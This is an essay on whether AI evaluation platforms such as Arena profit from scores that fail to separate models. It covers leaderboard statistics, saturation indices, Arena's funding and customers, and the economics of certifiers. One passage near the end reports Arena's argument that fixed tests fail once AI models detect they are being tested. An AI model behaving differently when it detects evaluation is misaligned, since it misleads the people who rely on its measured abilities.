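# Why evaluation platforms may benefit from scores that do not separate strong systems from weak ones

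## What does it mean for a score to tell systems apart?

An AI evaluation platform is an organisation that scores AI models made by others and publishes the results. Businesses consult the scores when they choose a model, investors when they choose a company to back, and governments when they write policy on AI. Many platforms also earn money from the companies they score, so a platform might benefit more from scores that leave no company clearly behind than from scores that separate strong systems from weak ones. Testing this requires some statistics first, because scores often fail to separate systems for reasons unrelated to money.

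Most scores reach the public on a leaderboard, a list of systems ranked by score. The evaluator (any person or body that scores systems made by others) usually runs either a benchmark or an arena. A benchmark host runs a fixed test, such as 500 mathematics problems with known answers, and reports the share that each model gets right. An arena has no fixed questions. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals which models they were only after the vote. It opened in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena, became a company under the name LMArena, and is now called Arena.

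### Compression, noise and misdirection

A score tells systems apart when it separates better ones from worse ones by more than measurement noise. It can fail to do so because the results are bunched too closely together, because the measurement is too noisy, or because the score measures the wrong thing.

Compression means that all the systems get nearly the same score. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) give the example of Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the five best models in their data scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Easy questions are a common cause. Chiang and colleagues had two 2023 models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat, answer 30 user requests on each of several topics, and had another model judge the answers. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the contests on programming games in Python but 53.3% of those on film recommendations,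 which is close to chance.

Marking can also make scores more similar, since a right-or-wrong mark discards whatever distinguishes one correct solution from another. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared answers in pairs on questions that the three strongest reference models had all solved, and the comparisons still helped tell models apart. They helped less as the researchers narrowed the set to questions that more of the reference models could solve.

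Noise means that the ranking reflects chance. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, describe an experiment from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) in which researchers entered identical copies of a model in Arena, and one copy finished several places above another. Fixed tests are noisy too. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, followed small models through training and found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 saved versions of a model. In their data, scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, were steady but too close together.

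Misdirection, where a score ranks systems by the wrong quality, is harder to spot because the order looks clear and may stay the same for months. *VisionArena* (2024) ranked models that can read images by the same kind of public vote. InternVL2 came first among the open models, those whose weights anyone can download, and the researchers attributed its place largely to the style of its answers rather than its capability. Benchmarks can misdirect too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 tests, set four aside because their scores depended on whether a model kept to the required answer format. Several of the four allowed only 25 tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), too few for a model that opens with a sentence of explanation.

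More data reduces the noise in a score, but it doesn't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. It may even make that score more persuasive, because its error bars shrink.

### From votes to ratings

Arena votes come in pairs, and a leaderboard needs one number per model. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, makes the conversion. It gives each competitor a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

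P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

Two systems of equal strength each have a probability of one half of winning a vote between them. A program estimates the strengths by searching for the values that make the observed votes most probable, and it can count a tie as half a win and half a loss. Adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction, so only the gaps between ratings have meaning.

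Arenas usually print the strengths on a scale that chess players know from the Elo rating system. Multiplying β by about 174 and adding a convenient constant turns the formula into

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the gap in rating points. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A gap of 200 points gives the stronger side 76% of contests, and 100 points gives it 64%. Read backwards, the formula turns a win rate p into a gap: D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

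The site first used the chess procedure, which adjusts ratings after every game so that recent games weigh more. It switched to a Bradley–Terry model in December 2023, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that then ran the site, explains why. Unlike a chess player, who improves or declines, a released model mostly stays the same, so the order of its games should not matter. The site also has the full record of votes and can fit them all at once. The new method gave more stable ratings, and confidence intervals (ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time) that matched the real uncertainty better. LMArena's published code for all its current leaderboards still fits a Bradley–Terry model, with an extension that adjusts for the style of the answers.

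Giving each competitor a single number is a strong simplification. GPT-4 had an enormous advantage over Llama on Python games and almost none on films, and a single strength averages the two, weighted by how often visitors ask about each. Chiang and colleagues calculate error bars that stay valid when the statistical model's assumptions fail, but these show the uncertainty in the best single number and don't measure how well a single number describes a system.

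### How many votes a gap needs

Hays and colleagues report that in March 2026 the first-ranked model in Arena beat the twentieth-ranked one 58% of the time. The formula converts that win rate to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.58 / 0.42), or about 56 points.

An evaluator can test whether one of the two systems is stronger by having them compete directly and collecting n votes. The standard error of the observed win share (its typical random error) is about 0.5 / √n, and the result excludes a tie at 95% confidence when the share exceeds one half by at least 1.96 standard errors. For a win share of 58%, that takes n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.08)², or about 150 votes. Halving a small gap quadruples the number of votes required. A rating gap of 5 points corresponds to a win rate of only 50.72%, which takes about 18,500 votes to distinguish from a tie.

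| Gap in points | Win rate of the stronger model | Direct votes to exclude a tie at 95% | Direct votes for an 80% chance of excluding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 | 100 |
| 56 | 58.0% | 150 | 300 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 | 38,000 |
| 3 | 50.4% | 51,500 | 105,000 |

If the true win rate is 58%, an evaluator who collects 150 votes has only an even chance of excluding a tie, because the observed share will fall below 58% about half the time. The larger counts in the table allow for this. In a power analysis, which Miller (2024) describes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the evaluator chooses the smallest gap worth detecting and the chance of detecting it, then solves for the sample size. Asking for an 80% chance roughly doubles the votes needed. Miller applies the same reasoning to fixed tests and finds, on illustrative but plausible assumptions, that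 an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy requires about 1,000 questions.

A real arena departs from these figures because the Bradley–Terry fit pools every vote. If A and B have both met C many times, those votes help estimate the gap between A and B even when A and B have never met. But indirect evidence is less efficient. If two models never meet and play only opponents of about their own strength, whose ratings are already well estimated, each needs about 300 votes to establish a 56-point gap between them and about 37,000 to establish a 5-point one. With 10,000 votes each, the arena can separate two models about 10 points apart. Hays and colleagues put the usual volume in Arena at tens to hundreds of votes per pair but thousands to tens of thousands per model, so most of the precision has to come from indirect comparison.

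Other features of an arena can raise or lower the number of votes needed to tell models apart. An arena can lower it by showing visitors the pairs whose order is most in doubt. Chiang and colleagues found in a simulation that this cut the votes needed to estimate pairwise win rates to a set precision from 6,800 to 4,400, but cut those needed for the ratings themselves only from 17,200 to 16,400. Ranking many models at once raises the number, because the confidence intervals have to be wider if all of them are to hold at the same time.

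The exact order at the top is still unreliable. First and twentieth place were 56 points apart, so neighbouring models were about 3 points apart on average. Settling the order of one such pair would take over 50,000 direct votes, or around 100,000 indirect votes for each model. Arena's voters almost certainly preferred the first model to the twentieth, but the order of the seventh and eighth was mostly luck.

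### An index of saturation

Fixed tests need a different measure. People in the field call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close together near the top, and Akhtar and colleagues turn this loose usage into a formula. It requires that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores approach the highest level anyone has reached on the test. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. A stagnant benchmark may start to separate models again when a better kind of model arrives, but a saturated one leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

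Their index takes the best score, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of test questions, n. The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace n with an effective size, m = n^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and the default is 0.5.
2. Compute the standard error of the gap, SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ).
3. Divide the gap by it: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Convert the ratio into an index between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

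An index near 1 means that the gap is tiny compared with the noise. The researchers label values below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and above 0.9 very high.

Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 92%. When α is 1, the effective size equals the actual size, and step 2 gives the ordinary standard error. The results differ greatly across three values of α.

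| α | Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34.8 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 (default) | 32 | 6.2 points | 0.48 | 0.79 | high |
| 1 (ordinary) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 2.73 | 0.0006 | very low |

The scores and the test are the same in every row. Under the default, the formula gives a test of 1,000 questions the precision of a test of 32, so the leader would have to be about 12 points ahead of the fifth model to pass the usual 95% threshold. With the ordinary standard error, it would need only 2.2 points, so its actual lead of 3 points counts as a real difference. α is therefore the researchers' choice, not a measurement of how noisy the test is. They say they chose the default because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with α at 1 the largest tests would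 have almost no measured noise, so size would dominate the comparison.

That is a reasonable motive for comparing 60 benchmarks of very different sizes, but it is a poor guide to whether one particular test separates its leaders. The ordinary standard error has faults too. Questions that come in groups, such as several about the same passage, carry less independent information than their number suggests. In Miller's paper, the correct standard error for the reading test DROP was about three times the ordinary one. However, two models that take the same test tend to miss the same questions, so comparing them question by question usually shrinks the error. For a test of 1,000 questions, the default multiplies the ordinary standard error by 5.6, which is more than even the DROP correction would justify.

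Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their index depends on its settings. When they moved α from 0.5 to 1, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. With α at 0, the correlation was 0.88 and 23.3% kept their label. Using the top three models instead of the top five gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% kept their label. They stress that most benchmarks that changed label moved only to a neighbouring one, but in the example above the label falls from high to very low. The index therefore works well for ranking benchmarks by how compressed they are, but counts based on its labels need more caution, including the finding that 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated.

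Recalculating three of their published cases with the ordinary standard error shows that the caution matters for some benchmarks but not others. Math-500, with an index of 0.92, has a ratio R of about 1.4, so its leaders remain tied by the 95% test. The leaders also remain tied on LiveBench, whose questions are regularly refreshed and whose R is about 0.6. On LiveCodeBench, the top five systems spread over 3.9 points on 1,000 questions. Its default index is a "high" 0.77, but its ordinary R is about 2.9, which comfortably separates first place from fifth.

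LiveBench also shows that the formula does not fully match the definition. The best models on LiveBench cluster around 79%, well short of a perfect score, which the researchers call stagnation. Yet LiveBench has an index of 0.99, higher than that of Math-500. The researchers treat the best score so far as the ceiling, so the formula has no term for the distance to a ceiling. A high index can therefore mean either that models have solved the test or that their progress on it has stalled. The formula also suits only metrics that average over a fixed set of questions, so Elo-style ratings need their own estimate of error.

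### The top few and the whole range

The index compares first place with fifth. Other researchers measure how well a test spreads out the entire field, and a benchmark can do well on one measure but poorly on the other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* takes the gap between the best model and the median model as a share of the possible range of scores. Heineman and colleagues define signal as the widest gap between any two models of similar training cost, divided by the average score. They define noise as the variation in scores between successive saved versions of one model in training. The ratio of signal to noise helped them identify which benchmarks were useful for choosing training data, while neither quantity alone did. That ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the ranking of small models matched the ranking of larger ones. Those models had at most a billion parameters,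 so the exact figure may not carry over to the systems at the top of public leaderboards.

The ratings LMSYS published in December 2023 show the contrast in an arena. GPT-4-Turbo led with 1,217 points, and the lowest model in the table had 1,016. With a gap that wide, the leader wins 76% of contests, and about a dozen direct votes could establish its lead. In the middle of the table, Tulu-2-DPO-70B had 1,105 points and Yi-34B-Chat had 1,102. Each rating was based on about 3,000 votes, but establishing the order of the two models would have taken about 51,500 direct votes.

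Leaderboard users differ in which systems they need a score to tell apart. A firm deciding whether a cheap model will do needs a score that separates systems across the whole range, and most leaderboards probably do this tolerably well. An investor comparing two leading AI developers needs a score that separates the top few systems, where a difference of a place or two can make headlines. A platform can therefore be right that its scores separate the field well even if, as critics complain, they separate the top five poorly.

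### When a tie is the right answer

Heineman and colleagues define a useful benchmark as one that should detect a true difference between models if one exists. When two systems are equally good, as identical copies of one model are, an informative evaluator reports a tie, and confidently ranking one above the other would be an error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that overlapping confidence intervals make it hard to tell which of two models is better, and Arena now shows each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow.

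Equal scores therefore don't prove that an evaluation has failed. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. GPT-4 and Llama may really have been equally good at recommending films. The tie would mislead only someone who took it to mean that the models were equally good in general, and the programming requests showed that they weren't. A critic who calls a tie a failure needs evidence from outside the score that the systems differ in the quality the score is supposed to measure.

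An accusation that platforms profit from uninformative scores contains three claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

The first claim is that the score failed for a stated group of systems and on a stated quality, through compression, noise or misdirection. The statistics above can settle much of this claim.

The second is that the platform gained from the score's failure to separate systems, for instance by keeping customers who would have left if the score had ranked them lower. It isn't enough that the platform did well overall, because the useful part of its work could account for that.

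The third claim, that the gain caused the failure or delayed its repair, is the hardest to support. Too few votes produce a noisy ranking no matter who funds the platform. Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently, but they did not record who funded each benchmark, so their data can neither support nor refute a financial cause. Better evidence would be a score that changed when the platform's income changed, or a difference between paid and unpaid evaluators facing the same technical problem. Even if a flaw began innocently, the claim holds if the platform knew how to repair it but held back because the repair would have reduced its income.

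## Who pays for leaderboards, arenas and benchmark hosting?

Visitors use Arena for free, and labs (organizations that develop AI models) pay nothing to have a public model ranked there. Arena's income comes from a private testing service, whose customers include labs that Arena ranks. Other evaluators are funded by subscriptions, a parent company or grants. An evaluator's source of funding determines who could punish it for an unwelcome score.

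### Arena's growth

Arena's founders, then researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, attracted their first voters with Amazon gift cards, according to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), a summary of an interview with the chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos. Usage fell to about 30 people a day before it grew again, largely through posts on Twitter. Angelopoulos says in Latent Space's podcast episode *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* that Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a legal entity for the project and gave it grants before the researchers had committed to starting a business. They incorporated in April 2025.

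| Date | Event | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million seed round | about $600 million | none yet |
| September 2025 | Launch of the paid service, AI Evaluations | – | – |
| January 2026 | $150 million Series A round | $1.7 billion | $30 million (December 2025) |
| June 2026 | Revenue announcement | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million Series B round | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

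The seed valuation is inferred from a press release in which LMArena (2026) called $1.7 billion nearly triple the earlier figure. The June revenue comes from Constantin (2026), *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, and the October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Annualised revenue is a recent rate of income scaled up to a full year, so Arena's $100 million figure for June means it was earning about $8.3 million a month, up from $2.5 million in December. Constantin reports that the chief executive acknowledged this revenue was not recurring, although some coverage described it as predictable subscription income. Customers pay for the testing they use and can stop when they like. Even so, investors valued Arena at about 57 times its annualised revenue in January and about 31 times in October,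 which assumes that labs will buy much more testing in future.

### What the labs buy

LMArena's AI Evaluations service gives a lab more detail than its model's rank on the public leaderboard. It reports how the model does in mathematics, coding, following instructions and long conversations, which TBPN Digest likens to a full body scan. At launch, LMArena also offered customers agreed delivery dates and representative samples of the underlying votes. Labs can use the service to compare versions of a model before release, and other businesses can use it to see which model suits their work.

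Arena charges customers by the number of battles (paired comparisons), votes and prompts they use, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Its income therefore depends on how much testing customers do and not, at least formally, on the results. Arena earns more under this pricing when models are close, because small gaps take far more votes to establish. However, a lab choosing between its own versions wants a clear answer, so scores that failed to separate them would make the product worse.

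Arena doesn't pay its voters, but it gives them free use of the newest models, sometimes before release. Arena pays to run those models, which was the main use of its $100 million seed round. This costs less than hiring people to judge answers. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares Arena with Mercor, which charges labs $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to grade what models write. The Nielsen in the title measures television audiences and sells the results to broadcasters and advertisers.

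Arena's free site attracts the people whose votes it sells to labs through its paid service. Arena would therefore lose money if its leaderboard bored visitors or drove away labs.

How much Arena depends on any one lab is harder to establish, because its announcements give only total revenue. Its January press release names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with. Sacra infers from the speed of Arena's growth that its early income came from a few large customers, mostly leading labs and big enterprises. The inference is reasonable, but it isn't based on a list of accounts. If it is correct, losing one of these customers would hurt Arena, and each would have more influence than a customer of a business with thousands of subscribers.

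Arena has also begun to sell model routing. Its product Max uses past votes to choose a model for each request, and a related service lets software developers send their own traffic through it. A router is of little use if it can't predict which model will do better. If this business grows, Arena will have a stronger financial reason to keep its data informative, although the data used for routing could be much more detailed than the public ranking.

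### Investors on both sides

Some of Arena's investors have also backed labs that it ranks. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led Arena's October round together. Lightspeed had earlier led a $3.5 billion round in Anthropic, which it announced in *Doubling Down on Anthropic*. That round was larger than Arena's valuation. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz has backed xAI and Mistral.

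These interests don't all favour the same model. Lightspeed gains when Anthropic's models look strong, and Khosla gains when OpenAI's do. The investors share an interest in Arena's growth, which depends on keeping all the large labs as customers. A partner at Felicis, which led the January round with the University of California's investment office, is an observer on Arena's board, according to Senkut, Deng and colleagues in *Benchmarking and Advancing the Progress of All AI Models*. The shareholdings create a conflict of interest, which is a reason for checks but not evidence that scores are biased. Nothing public indicates that any investor has tried to influence a ranking.

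### How other evaluators earn their money

Yupp, founded in 2024, tried nearly the same business as Arena. It gave people free access to many models and sold labs evaluations based on that use. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying labs, but announced its closure on 31 March 2026 because it had not found enough demand, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). A large audience is not enough to support an arena. Design Arena, a younger start-up, collects votes on websites, images and other designs that AI models produce, so the same labs are its natural customers.

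Scale AI sells labs training data made or checked by people, and also publishes the SEAL leaderboards. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale. Meta's models compete on such leaderboards, so it has an interest in a good score whether or not anyone pays for testing. Google, which develops the Gemini models, has owned Kaggle since 2017. Kaggle is a site for data science competitions that now also hosts AI benchmarks. Meta and Google each own much or all of an organisation that publishes their rivals' scores.

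Artificial Analysis runs its own tests of models' ability, price and speed. It sells subscriptions to businesses that choose models and private tests to companies that make or host them. Sacra considers it Arena's clearest direct competitor for the attention of model buyers. Buyers want to know which model is better for their money, so selling them subscriptions should give Artificial Analysis a reason to publish scores that separate models. Some of the companies that buy private tests also appear in its public tables.

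Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, and its leaderboards bring developers to a site that sells computing and business accounts. It benefits from an active community with many models to try, whichever model ranks first. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, runs FrontierCode, a test of AI-written code. The test brings Cognition publicity and a reputation for judging code well, while some of the labs it scores also sell coding agents.

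Public money and grants can replace fees from AI labs. The French government supports compar:IA, an arena for French-language use. METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, relies on donations and declines payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Nonprofits can still take lab money. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, built its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI.

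| Evaluator | Who pays | Is the payer ranked? | Does income depend on listing, volume or outcome? | What is disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Labs and other businesses | Labs are | Volume of private testing | Ranking code, some votes and total revenue, but not income per customer |
| SEAL | Scale AI, from its data business | Part-owner Meta and data customers are | None directly; Scale depends on data sales | Scores and Meta's stake; many test questions are secret |
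| Artificial Analysis | Subscribers and buyers of private tests | Some are | Subscriptions and volume of private tests | Scores and methods |
| Hugging Face | Users of paid computing and business accounts | Some are | Use of the site | Code and results for many leaderboards |
| Kaggle | Google and competition sponsors | Google is | None directly | Ownership and results |
| FrontierCode | Cognition, from product sales | It competes with ranked labs | None directly; good publicity may help sales | Scores and grading approach |
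| compar:IA | French government | No | Public budget | Datasets of votes and conversations |
| METR | Donors | No | Grants | Research reports and policy on lab payments |

None of these evaluators openly sells a place on its ranking. Labs could still pressure several of them by cancelling private tests, buying data elsewhere or changing the budgets of those they own. A table of fees would show only some of that pressure.

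### Markets that settle on Arena's order

Traders also bet on Arena's ranking. Prediction markets sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and several use Arena's text leaderboard to decide whether it did. In November 2024 the American exchange Kalshi (2024) filed terms for a contract on the gap in Arena points between OpenAI's best model and Google's. According to Accrue, a set of 25 markets on which company would have the best model at the end of January 2026 attracted $29.0 million of trading.

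The rules need to cover ties because Arena's ranks have often allowed for statistical error. Kalshi uses Rank (UB), which gives each model a rank of one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Kalshi's contract terms break such ties in favour of the model with the higher Arena score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. Robinhood's *Best AI this week*, a contract that settled on 20 June 2026, applied the same order.

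Polymarket, another exchange, breaks ties in rank by the unrounded score under its rules for the end of 2026, as reproduced by Struct. If those scores are also equal, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI. By contrast, under the rules of Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, a tie in rank made every outcome resolve to No.

Most of these rules ignore statistical uncertainty, so they name a winner even when the top models are statistically tied. Establishing a gap of half a point would take about 1.85 million direct votes, so a difference of a fraction of a point can settle a contract long before there are enough votes to show which model people prefer. The Robinhood and Polymarket contracts also use the ranking without Arena's adjustment for answer style, so a model can win partly because of how it presents its answers.

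Private information is another difficulty. Arena tests unreleased models and shares the results with the labs that made them, so some lab employees may know how a coming model will score. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?* bars employees of the source organisation, here Arena, from trading, along with anyone who holds important non-public information. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this ban works.

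### Arena's case for its neutrality

Angelopoulos mainly argues that selling first place would destroy the business, even for a nine-figure payment, because customers value Arena for its independence from the labs. In the conversation with Latent Space, he describes the public leaderboard as a charity and says that labs can't pay to get on or off it and that the scores reflect people's votes. When the company, as LMArena, raised its seed round, it similarly said that commercial needs should never compromise community trust or good science.

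One leaked contract could ruin Arena's reputation, which is a good reason to doubt that it sells ranks outright. That risk is less of a deterrent to favours that are hard to see, such as delaying a method change that would hurt a large customer. *Investing in LMArena* (Midha, 2025), written by one of Arena's backers, lists "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" among the company's substantial challenges. Arena doesn't publish its contracts with labs, so outsiders have to trust that it doesn't do paid favours.

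When it launched AI Evaluations, LMArena also promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It said it would give public and open models a sizable share of the comparisons, keep key datasets and research public, and offer flexible prices to open-weight developers and nonprofits. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) require it to finish testing any public model it starts testing and to publish the score.

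*The Leaderboard Illusion* accused LMArena of favouring large labs in private tests. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any lab may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that large labs submit more because they develop more. Outsiders can see which public models have a score and which models Arena has retired from battles, but not every private test or how Arena divides its capacity when too many labs want it. Arena could most easily favour a paying customer when it arranges private tests and allocates capacity, because it could do so without changing the published formula.

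Visitors can test the voting procedure more easily than the rest of Arena's case. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names affect the ranking. Arena argues that unpaid voters have no financial reason to vote carelessly or dishonestly. It also says that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so labs can't prepare for them. Visitors can confirm that the site hides the names and pays nothing, but checking the 70% figure would require the full record of prompts. Even a new prompt may closely resemble an old one.

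Arena gives outsiders something more substantial to check by publishing its ranking code and a fraction of its data. Since July 2025 it has also kept a public log of changes in method. Arena concludes that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". Researchers can run and criticise the formula, but they can only partly check the ranking. If Arena released a tenth of its votes, for example, an auditor's error bars would be about 3.2 times as wide as Arena's, too wide to check the order of systems with similar scores. The auditor would also have to trust that Arena had chosen the released votes fairly.

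Outsiders also can't fully check how Arena selects models for battles. Its policy reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of public models and allows it to show new and leading models more often. Arena says it reweights the votes so these choices don't bias the scores. Reweighting can prevent that bias if the recorded selection probabilities are right, but models that appear less often still have less precise scores. Outsiders can examine the reweighting code, but only Arena has the complete record of which models it showed and when.

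When Arena announced new funding and a new Alignment Index in October 2026, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use, because fixed tests fail once models detect that they are being tested. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) quotes the announcement. This argument for a neutral evaluator would apply equally to one that took no money from labs. An auditor could check whether Arena itself is neutral by comparing how it treated labs that paid with how it treated labs that didn't, which would require the full voting records and a list of paying customers.

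## When does an evaluator gain by hiding differences?

An evaluator paid by the companies it scores gains from blurring their scores only under certain conditions. Economists have worked out these conditions mostly by studying certifiers, firms that examine a product and vouch for it to buyers who can't judge it themselves. In their models, a paid certifier can have several reasons to hide differences, but each depends on assumptions about buyers, sellers and fees that often fail in AI evaluation.

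### A certificate that reveals almost nothing

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, analysed a certifier with no competitors. The certifier can learn the quality of products, which sellers know but buyers don't, and chooses what to reveal. Lizzeri showed that in a class of such markets the certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. Buyers learn very little, yet the certifier can capture a large share of the gains from trade.

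A small example shows why. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The product is worth its quality to a buyer and nothing to its seller, and buyers pay whatever they expect it to be worth. The certifier charges every seller the same fee, F.

If the certifier publishes exact quality and charges a fee F, sellers of poor products don't buy a certificate, and buyers infer that uncertified products come from the bottom of the range. If every seller with quality above x buys one, uncertified products are worth x/2 on average. A seller with quality x is indifferent when x − F = x/2, so x = 2F, and the certifier earns F(1 − 2F) per seller in the market. Its earnings peak at 1/8 when the fee is 1/4 and the upper half of sellers buy certificates.

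Now suppose the certifier reveals only that a seller holds a certificate. If every seller has one, buyers learn nothing about which products are better, and a certified product is worth 1/2 on average. Buyers assume that a seller without a certificate has the worst product, and offer nothing for it. Even the worst seller will therefore pay a fee of up to 1/2, so the certifier earns 1/2, four times as much as before.

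A pass mark gives buyers a reason to assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, which would otherwise look arbitrary because every seller in this market has one. If the certifier passes every product above a mark p, passing products are worth (1 + p)/2 on average and the others p/2, so a pass adds 1/2 to the price wherever the mark lies. Lowering the mark brings in more customers at the same fee. The certifier therefore sets it just above 0, and products without a pass really are almost worthless.

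The flat fee matters as much as the buyers' suspicion. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) calculates that the most a certifier can earn in such markets is the average difference between what a product is worth to buyers and the least its seller could get without a certificate. In the example, this limit is 1/2, which the nearly empty certificate reaches. A certifier that publishes exact quality can also reach it by charging more for better grades, such as 0.9 for quality 0.9 and 0.2 for quality 0.2. With a flat fee, the certifier has to pool weak sellers with strong ones, because otherwise the weak sellers won't pay.

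*How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) raises a different problem, in a related model where the seller doesn't know an asset's quality before testing it. A test fee high enough to take the seller's whole gain also allows an equilibrium in which the seller never pays for the test. The same can happen in the example above. If nobody buys a certificate, buyers have no reason to think badly of uncertified products, so they pay 1/2 for them. Even a certificate that convinced buyers of perfect quality would then raise the price by only 1/2, which just covers a fee of 1/2. The certifier gets its large income only if sellers expect one another to pay.

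Labs seldom face the choice these sellers do. Arena ranks public models free of charge, and other evaluators can test any model on sale without asking its maker. Buyers therefore can't infer much from a model's absence, which may only mean that it is new or untested. Suppose buyers in the example likewise infer nothing from a missing certificate and value every uncertified product at the average, 1/2. The table shows the certifier's income per seller at the best flat fee for each policy.

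| What the certifier reveals | Buyers infer low quality from a missing certificate | Buyers infer nothing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| A pass for the upper half | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Only that the seller has a certificate | 1/2 | 0 |

Without the inference, the certifier earns nothing from the empty certificate, because it can't raise a price that is already 1/2. The certifier now does best by passing only the upper half of products. It still hides differences among the products that pass, but it has to separate good products from bad ones to earn anything.

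Buyers can also try AI models for themselves, often within minutes. If half of the buyers in the example discovered quality this way, the market for certificates would shrink and every amount in the table would halve, but the same policy would still earn the most.

Rival certifiers are a greater threat to a certifier that hides differences. If a competitor offers exact grades for 1/10 while the first certifier charges 1/2 for a certificate that doesn't distinguish between sellers, every seller with quality above 1/10 gains by switching. Lizzeri found that competition can lead to full disclosure. AI evaluators have rivals too, but they measure different things, so a lab that does badly on one ranking can advertise its place on another.

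Labs also decide how good to make their models, whereas the sellers in the example can't change their quality. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let the seller choose. They found that a certifier gives the seller more reason to provide good products, though quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. The certifier could do equally well with full disclosure or with partial, noisy disclosure, so a paid rater in that market has no particular need to hide anything.

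### Coarse grades that attract more sellers

Certifiers that want only to inform the public may also withhold detail. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) explain that this can encourage more sellers to apply, which takes time and money. A middling seller won't apply for an exact grade that reveals it to be middling, but may apply for a simple pass that it shares with better sellers. The public can gain more information from the extra applicants than it loses from the missing detail.

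In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's version of the example, quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. If an application costs the seller 0.4, only sellers above 0.8 apply under exact grading, and the buyers' average squared error in judging quality is 0.043. With a pass mark of 0.5, the whole upper half applies and the error falls to 0.021. An honours scheme that gives a plain pass between 0.4 and 0.8 and an exact grade above that lowers the error to 0.011. If an application costs only 0.1, exact grading has an error of 0.0007, compared with 0.021 for the pass mark. But an honours scheme is still more accurate than exact grading, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that the most informative scheme always hides something.

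Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument requires that sellers can refuse to be rated. They point out that camera makers can't stop reviewers from rating cameras, so review sites publish fine-grained scores. They also found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 mandatory labels did. The comparison is suggestive, but they acknowledge that governments may prefer to impose labels where quality is easy to measure.

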